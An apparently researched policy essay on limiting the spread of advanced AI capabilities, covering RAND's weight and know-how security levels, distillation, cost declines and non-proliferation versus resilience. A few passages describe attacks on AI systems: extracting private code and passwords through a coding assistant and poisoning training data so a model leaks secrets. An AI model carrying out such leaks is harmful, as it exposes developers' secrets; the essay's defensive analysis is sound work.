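# Limiting the Spread of Advanced AI Capabilities: Security Measures Beyond Protecting Infrastructure and Model Weights

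## How AI capabilities spread, and what protecting model weights covers

The diffusion of AI capabilities is their spread, by any route, from the people who first have them to others. Most of it happens through ordinary commerce and science, as companies sell access to their models, researchers publish methods, and engineers change jobs. It becomes a security matter when a capability could do serious harm, such as by helping someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, or when a government wants to keep a lead over a rival state.

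Efforts to limit the spread of AI capabilities have focused on protecting the file that holds a trained model's weights. But capabilities can spread beyond a company without that file leaving it, so people who work on AI security disagree about how much protecting the file and the machines around it can limit the spread.

### Weights, training and the API

A large AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each step of the model's calculation influences the next. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers and uses the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and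 sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, put the file for today's leading models at several terabytes.

Training sets the weights, usually in three stages. In pre-training, the weights start out random, and the model predicts the next token across trillions of words of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. The resulting model encodes a great deal of knowledge but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a far smaller set of worked examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, for example by checking whether code runs, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The worked examples used in fine-tuning can come from people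 or from another model. Training one model on the outputs of another is known as distillation.

Advanced AI models cost a lot to train but very little to use. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, still the standard reference on the subject, the American research institute RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, or design, but RAND thought an attacker might infer that from the structure of the weights.

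Most customers use a model through an API, an interface that sends their requests to the provider's computers and returns only the output, so they never hold the weights. Because every request passes through those computers, the provider can log it, filter it, refuse it or close the customer's account. A developer that releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, gives up all of these controls.

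What people can do with a model can depend heavily on the controls around its weights. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of a company document. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general release behind broad automatic filters but kept Mythos 5 for invited users. Someone who stole the shared weights could run the model without any filters.

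### RAND's five security levels

RAND concentrated on weights because they combine everything a developer has spent on data, computing and research, and because they are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and many colleagues need to know it anyway. Few people need to read the whole weight file, and its size makes it hard to move unnoticed. Size may be becoming less of an obstacle, however. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that weights can be compressed far more than standard practice suggests, enough in their model of such a theft to cut the time for smuggling them out from months to days.

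RAND used interviews with 32 experts to list 38 ways to obtain model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and for each class defined a security level (SL), the protection a developer needs against those attackers. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
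|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login; logs of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Sign-off by several people for sensitive access; software interfaces that make copying hard |
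| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

SL1 is roughly what a firm gets by using a modern cloud provider and turning on the security settings. SL5 would mean rethinking how companies build data centres. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024, it judged SL5 impossible to reach with existing products. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* provided a first set of detailed requirements for SL5 in 2026.

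The levels are based on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a number in the low tens. A company "at SL3" therefore has a certain set of equipment and practices, but the more capable the attacker, the less certain it is that these would stop them.

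### Where the leading developers stand

In its August 2026 risk report, as rud.is summarises it, Anthropic described protections designed against cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders, and states that can chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer (one working at the highest current level of general capability), including itself, meets the standard of defending against these attackers. The company listed ten controls, including caps on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to weights, but it blacked out caveats on six of them, and readers cannot tell which six.

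Outside assessments reach about the same conclusion. On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are both at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The rating came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, said on the record that neither is fully at SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the story.

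Anthropic's objection is partly fair, but its own account does not rate its security much higher. RAND's third class of attacker includes disgruntled employees, so a company that excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers may well fall slightly short of SL3. The evidence for OpenAI is thinner and comes from outsiders. One of them, the commentator attacksurfaceai, places frontier companies in general at about SL3 in *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

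Both companies are trying to improve. In November, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that they had been recruiting from American intelligence agencies to counter state espionage. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's next frontier model to allow more work on safety and security. He said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

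Competition, however, discourages companies from adopting costly safeguards alone. Anthropic rewrote its risk policy in 2026, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research centre GovAI, describes the company's reasoning that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a developer that bears the cost alone may fall behind. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it would like to see required of everyone, and SL4 is in the second list. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that if the industry-wide list describes what safety requires, a company doing less is doing too little by its own standard. These points can both be true, and together they suggest that companies will not reach SL4 soon through voluntary effort.

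### Six routes out

Weight security exists to stop AI capabilities from spreading through the theft of model weights. Past leaks are partial precedents for such theft. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

Know-how leaks more easily than model weights. A useful training technique may fit in a sentence, and Toner noted that such secrets often move between companies and countries when researchers change employer. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took information about how the company develops its technology. Weight security protects know-how only where the same measures cover both, as with staff vetting or well-protected laptops. RAND later wrote a separate framework for protecting know-how because,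 as its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains, know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people and can't be isolated as a single file.

Distillation can copy a model's capabilities without access to its weights. The copier opens accounts, collects the model's answers and trains another model on them. In September 2026, three US agencies warned that six China-based firms had done this to American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Weight security offers limited protection against distillation. RAND lists it among its 38 attacks, and its SL3 measures include a cap on the number of requests from one set of credentials. But RAND's scope excludes the misuse of legitimate APIs in general, and securing the weights does not stop a copier from collecting the model's answers.

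In an open release, the developer deliberately makes the model's weights public. Weight security has a role only before publication because, as RAND put it, there is no value in securing particular copies afterward.

Derivative models are made from existing ones by further training, modification or distillation. Protecting a closed model's weights prevents derivatives made from a stolen copy, but not those made from open-weight downloads or collected outputs. Each of these derivatives can in turn be used to make others.

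The last route is independent rediscovery, in which another team works out the same methods using its own chips and data. Protecting model weights does not prevent this. Toner told the Senate committee that Chinese AI scientists and engineers are innovative, and that it would be a mistake to make policy as if their advances came only from theft.

People can also gain unauthorized use of a capability without copying the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. The key gave access to Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, for roughly two weeks. The contractors came in through the API and took no weights, so the controls protecting the weights did not apply.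 Anthropic was able to shut off their access within 90 minutes of learning of it, which it could not have done if they had stolen the weights.

### How much spread remains

Most accounts treat weight security as necessary because theft, unlike distillation, hands over the whole model at once. The thief can modify the model freely and doesn't need a world-class research team or months of training. Distillation gives a competitor something much narrower, mainly training data for a model it must still build. Toner stressed that distillation cannot take a model wholesale. Controls on customers and outputs also depend on the weights being secure, since an attacker who has the weights doesn't need an account.

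Anthropic said in its August report, according to rud.is, that customer checks and defences against distillation make stealing a model's weights more attractive, because they make its abilities harder to obtain through ordinary access. A developer that adds such measures will need stronger weight security than before.

People disagree about how much AI capabilities would still spread if model weights were secure. One can argue that the gap between SL3 and what a state can do is the most serious weakness and should get any additional funding first. Toner's testimony partly supports this view by warning that too narrow a focus on distillation could draw effort from other threats, though those threats include leaks of know-how as well as theft of weights. The counterargument is that others catch up quickly. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, put the American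 lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The blogger at rud.is goes further and considers the freely available GLM 5.3 as capable as the restricted Mythos 5, but offers no test results for the comparison. If either is roughly right, even perfect weight security protects a lead of less than a year, and its value depends on how much that delay matters.

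Others whom Axios cites doubt that the race is so close, because good benchmark scores do not show that China has solved its shortages of computing power and infrastructure. If the lead is short, the cause could be original research, distillation, hired staff or a theft that nobody noticed. Such a theft is hard to dismiss, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. Toner also found the public evidence inconclusive on distillation, but thought distillation probably gave Chinese developers some benefit without being the main reason they keep up. Nobody outside the companies and the intelligence services, and perhaps nobody inside them, can yet say how much each route contributes to the spread.

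## Choosing a goal: what to hold back, from whom and for how long

Judging a security measure meant to limit diffusion requires a goal that names a capability, an adversary and a length of delay. RAND's framework for protecting know-how leaves developers to decide which techniques and attackers matter. Governments sometimes act without a clear goal. Toner told Robert Wiblin that there had been very little agreement on what American export controls were meant to achieve. Politicians could unite behind hurting China without settling what result they wanted or how they would know the policy was working.

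Events in 2026 show why the goal has to name a capability. In May, Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Anyone trying to preserve a general lead would have counted that as a failure, but British and American government testers found K3 well below the leading models at hacking, as Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports. Hacking ability spread a few months later. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that Moonshot's next model matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Moonshot published that model's weights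 in November, five months after Mythos 5 appeared.

### Commercial leads, rival states and small groups

A company protecting a commercial lead wants to stay ahead of firms that already have money, chips and engineers. It needs to delay them only until its next model is ready. Its main worries are distillation and departing staff. It has no reason to turn away ordinary customers, because it wants to sell access.

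A government cannot rely on cost to keep a capability from a rival state, because that state can pay for any training run and can order a theft. The useful measures protect things that money cannot quickly buy, such as advanced chips, unpublished methods, and weights guarded against state hackers.

Both cases concern who is ahead. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls such aims frontier targets, because they concern the best systems at any given time. Export controls on chips suit a frontier target, since a leading computing cluster may contain hundreds of thousands of chips, but they are useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

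Keeping a dangerous skill from small groups is what Toner calls a fixed-capability target. A model that can help a novice make smallpox does not become safer when a better model comes out. Sella Nevo, who worked on both RAND reports, made the same point about dangerous models generally in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. A small group is unlikely to break into a well-guarded data centre, but it can wait for an open release or a cheap copy, or sign up for an account. The measures that matter against such groups are therefore decisions about release, checks on customers, and controls outside AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

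These goals can conflict. Giving hospitals and software maintainers early access to a strong hacking model helps protect them against small groups, but every extra account is another one a competitor could use to collect outputs.

### How quickly an expensive capability becomes cheap

According to RAND, better methods halved the computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, if the price of computing stays the same, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost $12.5 million in two years and about $1.6 million in four. The wait before a group with budget B can afford a capability that costs C today is 8 × log₂(C/B) months. A group with $1 million would have to wait 53 months, or about 4.4 years, for the $100 million capability.

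RAND's figure works out at a 2.8-fold fall each year. Most newer estimates are faster, and they vary widely:

- *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derived about 3.5-fold a year from the length of the tasks that models can complete.
- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 38 benchmarks on a single scale and got about sixfold by their main method.
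- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at the cheapest model to reach each level of capability and finds a halving every two months.

The table applies some of these rates to the $100 million capability.

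| Yearly fall in computing needed | Cost after two years | Cost after four years | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | $25 million | $6.3 million | 6.6 years |
| 2.8-fold (RAND) | $12.5 million | $1.6 million | 4.4 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | $1 million | $10,000 | 2 years |
| 50-fold (high end of Epoch AI's range) | $40,000 | $16 | 1.2 years |

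The fastest rates clearly cannot continue for four years, because they would bring the cost of training such a model down to $16. But even at the slower rates, keeping a capability from others permanently looks hopeless, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the cost. A capability that is ten times as expensive stays out of a group's reach for an extra 27 months at RAND's rate, and for an extra 12 months at Epoch AI's. To keep it out of reach for good, the authorities would have to police smaller and smaller training runs, until they were monitoring ordinary computers.

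Several assumptions behind the calculation may make the delay look shorter than it is. One is that followers have the same methods as leaders, which is often untrue because leading developers now publish far less than they did. Secrecy also distorts the estimates. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that developers with better unpublished methods may also choose different amounts of computing, so a statistical model that uses only computing, results and dates can attribute progress to the wrong cause. The eight-month estimate's main author, writing for Epoch AI, accepts that true progress could be as much as nine times slower.

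Developers with small budgets may also benefit less from new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. If that pattern holds, much of the measured progress is available only to those who can afford big runs. But the evidence comes from small experiments, which the study extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

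The calculation also counts only the final training run. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final run of its V3 model, but that figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by RAND put the company's spending on hardware at well over $500 million. "Fixed performance" in the eight-month estimate refers to how well a model predicts text, which is only loosely related to its ability to attack a power grid.

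Other assumptions may overstate the delay. Chips also get cheaper. If their price-performance doubles every two years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, the $12.5 million falls to $6.3 million. More importantly, the calculation is for a group that must train its own model from scratch, but open releases, theft and distillation can all shorten the wait.

A rough check suggests that followers move faster than RAND's rate implies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. At RAND's rate, a tenfold disadvantage should leave Zhipu more than two years behind. Yet Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places Zhipu's GLM-5.3 about half a year behind the best closed models. Total spending is a crude measure of what any one model cost, and the comparison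 does not show how much of Zhipu's speed came from better methods and how much from distillation or theft. Still, a planner who expects cost alone to delay followers by two years is probably overestimating the delay.

### Why leaders get new capabilities first

Falling costs do not by themselves erase a lead. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) model performance as depending on how much computing money buys and how much performance that computing yields. When either improves, a given level of performance becomes cheaper (the access effect) and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect).

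They illustrate this with a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. As efficiency improves, the large developer reaches some "Capability X" first, the company later and the individual last. By then, the large developer has moved well past X. In practice, leaders have also raised their budgets faster than others, which widens the gap.

As a result, someone usually sees a dangerous capability before it spreads. Pilz and colleagues call the time in between a critical period. Developers can use it to warn governments and to find software flaws with their stronger models before attackers with weaker ones do.

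Pilz and colleagues also explain when a lead stops helping. Where performance reaches a ceiling, as it did long ago for recognising handwritten digits, followers catch up however much the leader spends. A lead also helps little where attack is much easier than defence. For example, an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a slightly weaker model. They want governments to prepare ways of restricting such capabilities early. In practice, a better model also protects only those who use it, and developers may not build defensive tools unless a government pays for them.

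### Non-proliferation

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose denying dangerous AI to malicious actors, roughly as states deny them nuclear material. Toner describes three parts to their plan: tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of models that people could misuse, and building technical safeguards into the models. They address rivalry between great powers separately, through a form of deterrence based on sabotage.

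Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind the plan. AI could make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new pathogen, some people will try, existing defences would not reliably stop them, and one success could kill millions. She rejects only the conclusion that access should be denied indefinitely, because the cost of building a given AI capability keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The regime would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

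The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan defend the position of their essay "AI as Normal Technology" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They note that nuclear non-proliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and that it was enforceable only because enriched uranium is hard to do without. They say AI has no such physical bottleneck. That claim is right for a capability a few years old but too strong for a new one, which may need a cluster of chips that is expensive and hard to hide.

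Defenders of non-proliferation reasonably reply that a temporary barrier can still be worth building. If a single attack could kill millions, two years without one matters a great deal. Toner finds that many advocates, when pressed, want something like this, with open releases delayed by a year or two and protection against Chinese theft. By the calculation above, that goal is still feasible, but a permanent barrier is feasible only if training stops getting cheaper or the public accepts very intrusive surveillance.

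### Using the delay to prepare defences

Toner proposes treating the delay as an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available. Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back the release of new models or by spotting the danger earlier, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps novices with biological work. Defenders could use the time to train the operators of power and water systems, build better security tools, stockpile protective equipment or expand disease monitoring.

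*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Bernardi and colleagues, describes preparation as a repeating cycle of assessing risks, identifying possible responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. The paper defines resilience as a society's capacity to keep repeating this cycle. It warns that this is unusually difficult with AI because the technology develops quickly and its use can lead to harm indirectly.

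The main problem is whether the buffer is long enough, and software security offers a test. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, many computer systems already go unpatched for months or years. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it also began Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders access so that they can find and fix flaws. Just Security judged that the restriction would only buy time, and an open-weight model did match Mythos 5 five months later. Five months is enough to fix widely used software whose maintainers have the best models, but not enough for a small hospital that installs updates once a year or for open-source developers without the staff to handle reports of flaws.

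A commentary in Lawfare adds that a buffer still needs a plan for using it. It compares restrictions on models to pandemic lockdowns, which helped only when governments paired them with a way out. Toner concedes much of this. She does not expect adaptation to prevent every catastrophe if several threats arrive within a few years, or if new techniques suddenly improve models that are already public. She argues that adaptation is still better than the alternatives, and she is probably right about capabilities that defenders can realistically counter.

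### Resilience instead of restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan put far less weight on holding capabilities back. They worry about measures that act on predicted harm, burden companies instead of attackers, and bypass normal lawmaking. They also expect such measures to expand in scope. A government that wanted to deny access permanently would have to restrict open-weight models, then approve each release, and perhaps control where researchers may travel. A strategy that depends on a single barrier fails all at once if someone finds a cheaper way to train.

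Resilience spreads the defence across society. When computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, the response was better browsers, rewards for reporting flaws and faster patching, rather than restrictions on access to computers. Automated tools have long found software flaws at a scale no human could match. They were free to everyone, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that governments can intervene at the many steps between knowing how to make a weapon and making it, such as obtaining materials and equipment, whether or not AI was involved.

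The comparison with older tools is imperfect because an attacker who used them to find a flaw still needed the skill to turn it into a break-in and then move through a network. AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 on tests that measure whether a model can carry out that longer sequence.

Experience so far partly supports the resilience view. In October 2026 security teams faced a surge of critical flaws, including some in the programming language PHP and the code-hosting service GitLab. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) interprets the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, but expects the surge in discoveries to take a long time to level off. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance also appears to be planning for resilience. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) infers from the alliance's June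 warning that its members no longer think strong hacking capabilities can be confined to benign users.

Kapoor and Narayanan give the best argument against relying on resilience alone when they explain why it has been neglected. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they doubt that the US government is good at any of these. They also accept that restricting access may help in the short run. In practice, their position is close to Toner's, though they disagree about how much effort a few months' delay deserves. Some recent proposals combine the two approaches. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, for example, recommends both resilience and a longer American lead, partly to gain time for managing risks.

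### Unix, cryptography and copied music

In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, Alec Muffett argues that history has already shown RAND's recommendations to be useless for frontier models, though sensible for a company's personnel database. His main precedent is Unix, an operating system owned by AT&T. Universities needed its source code for research, so AT&T supplied it under strict licences, which programmers widely ignored. Around 1995 the free alternative Linux became good enough to replace Unix, and most commercial versions died out. Muffett sees the same pattern in government attempts to control cryptography and in the music and film industries' fight against copying. He concludes that those who share openly and innovate quickly will win.

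By Muffett's own dates, though, control over Unix lasted about twenty years. The control was leaky and annoying, but a delay that long would be very useful to anyone trying to hold back a dangerous capability. AT&T had also given the code to thousands of outsiders, whereas a closed developer gives customers only outputs. As evidence that AI is following the same course, Muffett points out that hobbyists can now run models with 671 billion parameters (weights) on $1,500 computers. They can do so because DeepSeek published such models, so this isn't evidence of how well security works.

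Cryptography is a better example of a control that failed. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, the US government limited exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and investigated a programmer for releasing code, before court rulings and executive decisions undid most of the restrictions. But encryption mainly protects its users, so its spread strengthened defence, whereas a model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and one that designs pathogens may help attackers far more.

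Stolen weights resemble copied music in one important way: a single leaked copy is enough for them to spread, so they need good protection before any leak. But Muffett's precedents cannot settle the choice of goal, because when control over songs or operating systems failed, the owners lost money. His advice to share and move fast may well be right for a company seeking a commercial lead, but it doesn't help with a capability that could kill people on the day it becomes public.

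### What a written goal must answer

Anyone designing or judging a set of measures should be able to find answers to these questions in the goal:

- **Which capability, and which test shows that a model has it?** "Advanced AI" is too vague. "Can break into a defended company network without human help" is something that a laboratory can test.
- **Who should not have it?** The answer should include the adversary's budget, chips and skill, and the routes it is likely to use.
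- **Is the aim to stay ahead or to withhold a fixed ability?** A lead can survive the spread of last year's model. A ban on a particular skill cannot.
- **How long a delay, counted from when?** The clock could start when a developer first detects the capability, when it announces the model, or when customers get access.
- **What will happen during the delay?** Someone has to be responsible for each defence, and the time it needs should fit inside the delay.
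- **What may the measures cost, and who pays?** The cost includes lost sales, slower research and legitimate users turned away, as well as the limits on surveillance that the designers will not cross.
- **What would end the restriction or tighten it?** An equivalent open-weight model might make it pointless. Evidence that defence is impossible might justify going further.

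## Protecting research know-how

A developer that wants to stay ahead of well-funded rivals has to protect both its models and what its staff know about building them. RAND calls this know-how "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques, methods and design knowledge that make AI systems noticeably better or cheaper. These include ways to train a model, improve it after training, or run it efficiently. The term excludes model weights, raw data and anything already public.

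### Why know-how is hard to contain

The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is an example of an insight. Earlier language models read a text one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words in a passage directly with one another, so many chips can work on the passage at once. Explaining the core of the idea takes two sentences, yet a 26-fold gain, as measured in the larger of the two training runs described earlier, would cut the cost of a $26 million run to $1 million. Participants in RAND's study thought that an idea this compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

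A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its researchers need know-how for their daily work. A single training recipe may exist as code on several laptops, in a design document, a chat thread and slides for management, and in the memories of the people who devised it. Each of these is open to a different kind of theft. RAND saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

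Stolen know-how can also improve every model the thief builds afterward, although, unlike stolen weights, it doesn't give them a model to run. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had stolen this method before it was published could have made each of their later models much more useful.

A stolen recipe for training a frontier model mainly helps rival companies and states, because the thief still needs chips, data and engineers to use it. Small groups gain more from cheap methods of improving a finished model, which they can apply to open-weight models. A developer's goal therefore affects which insights it should guard most closely.

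### Forty-four ways to lose an idea

RAND published its study of the problem in July 2026. Twenty experts took part, half at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half remotely. They judged whether each class of attacker could carry out each attack, and whether defences could limit it. RAND scored the answers on a five-point scale and compared the attack and defence scores to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. It also held 45-minute interviews with eight experts and asked participants to comment on a draft.

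The results are structured opinion, mostly from security specialists. RAND's list of participants includes one expert in AI research and one in AI safety, so the people who would have to work under the restrictions had little say in them. RAND did not publish scores for individual attacks, and readers cannot see how closely the experts agreed on any one attack.

The study lists 44 attack vectors, or ways of obtaining an insight without permission, in nine categories:

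| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Exploiting software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising credentials | 3 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access controls | 2 | Breaking the login or encryption system |
| Bypassing access controls | 2 | Finding a less secure copy of a document |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Getting restricted code out of a coding assistant |
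| Human intelligence | 7 | Drawing out details in a friendly conversation |
| Access to data or networks | 9 | Photographing a whiteboard through a window |
| Physical access | 9 | Reading a screen over someone's shoulder |
| Supply chain | 4 | Tampering with open-source software the company uses |

RAND carried over 38 of these attack methods from its work on model weights and added six. Five of the new methods work because people can pass on an idea by talking or pick it up by watching: drawing information out of staff, learning from former employees, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance inside it, and looking over shoulders. The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a less secure place.

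The experts rated human and organisational weaknesses as highly feasible routes for all five classes of attacker, including an amateur with a few days and $1,000. RAND's examples are exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, tricks played on staff, and compromised software from suppliers. These work mainly because defenders make mistakes. Other human operations on the list, such as training an agent and placing them in a research team, take far more time and money than an amateur has. A company should therefore fix its ordinary mistakes before it spends heavily on stopping spies.

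Some of the evidence comes from outside AI. RAND cites a 2016 experiment in which friendly hackers tried to capture sensitive information by sight at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

AI tools are a newer way for research secrets to leak. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may suggest lines from a secret project to an engineer who isn't allowed to see it. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could use GitHub's Copilot Chat to extract code and passwords from private projects.

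### What the five levels change at work

RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing know-how into separate areas and giving people access only to what their work requires. Anyone who breaks into one compartment, or recruits someone inside it, learns only part of how the company builds its models. RAND defines five insight security levels, each adding to the one below, and matches them to the same five classes of attacker as its security levels for model weights.

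To illustrate them, RAND describes a fictional company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing. Dr Chen, who works on the data team, needs to know how the recipe performs with different kinds of data. If the company doesn't compartmentalize information and has lax habits, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr Chen downloads it to her laptop.

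At level 1, the company logs the exchange and protects its accounts with multifactor login. It uses software to monitor important devices for intruders, and staff sign confidentiality agreements that cover insights. But Dr Chen, or anyone who steals any employee's login, can still open the training team's files and read the whole recipe.

At level 2, she has to ask her manager, who contacts the head of the training team. The team head sends a summary of how the recipe depends on the data. Only custom and the managers' judgement limit what she receives. The company also encrypts laptops, requires approval for browser extensions, trains staff to recognise spying, and follows a set procedure when someone leaves.

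Level 3 makes the compartments formal. The training team becomes ALPINE and the data team becomes SUMMIT, and staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment they enter. Someone in ALPINE prepares a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques and sends it to SUMMIT through a logged channel. The monitoring system raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent SUMMIT anything before. Staff can no longer use personal devices or, in most cases, USB drives. They have to keep their desks clear, and the company screens new hires and watches for unusual behaviour on its systems.

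By level 4, two people in ALPINE must approve the request. Dr Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if the copy leaked, and the operating system tracks any document she bases on it. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker who broke into all of SUMMIT's servers still could not read ALPINE's data. Staff also need approval for foreign travel, and must report relationships that could expose them to pressure and submit papers and blog posts for review. They can work remotely only from approved fixed locations, are searched when they leave secure areas, and cannot use AI coding assistants hosted by outside vendors. The company may plant slightly altered versions of its recipes to find out who leaks them.

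At level 5, Dr Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. An administrator passes on her request, a security officer checks the summary, and two people carry it between shielded buildings on a storage device. Nobody works from home. Staff in the most sensitive compartments belong to no others, need something like a national security clearance, and might have to live on site.

RAND considers the first two levels cheap and thinks many developers may already meet them. It compares level 3 to what security-conscious defence contractors do. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company operates and might require government help. RAND advises companies that might need secure buildings and vetting systems to start planning early, because these can take years to set up.

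The experts largely agreed on the first two levels. At higher levels, some cybersecurity specialists doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most participants with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against states. RAND's story shows why compartments should limit a theft, but it does not test whether they do. RAND also acknowledges that strict separation is especially difficult because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

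### Three known losses

Toner classifies the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging as a loss of algorithmic secrets. The case shows that employees' conversations can be worth stealing even without code or weights. Limiting sensitive discussions to the relevant teams, as at level 2, might have reduced what the intruder could read. It is not publicly known how valuable the information was or whether a competitor used it.

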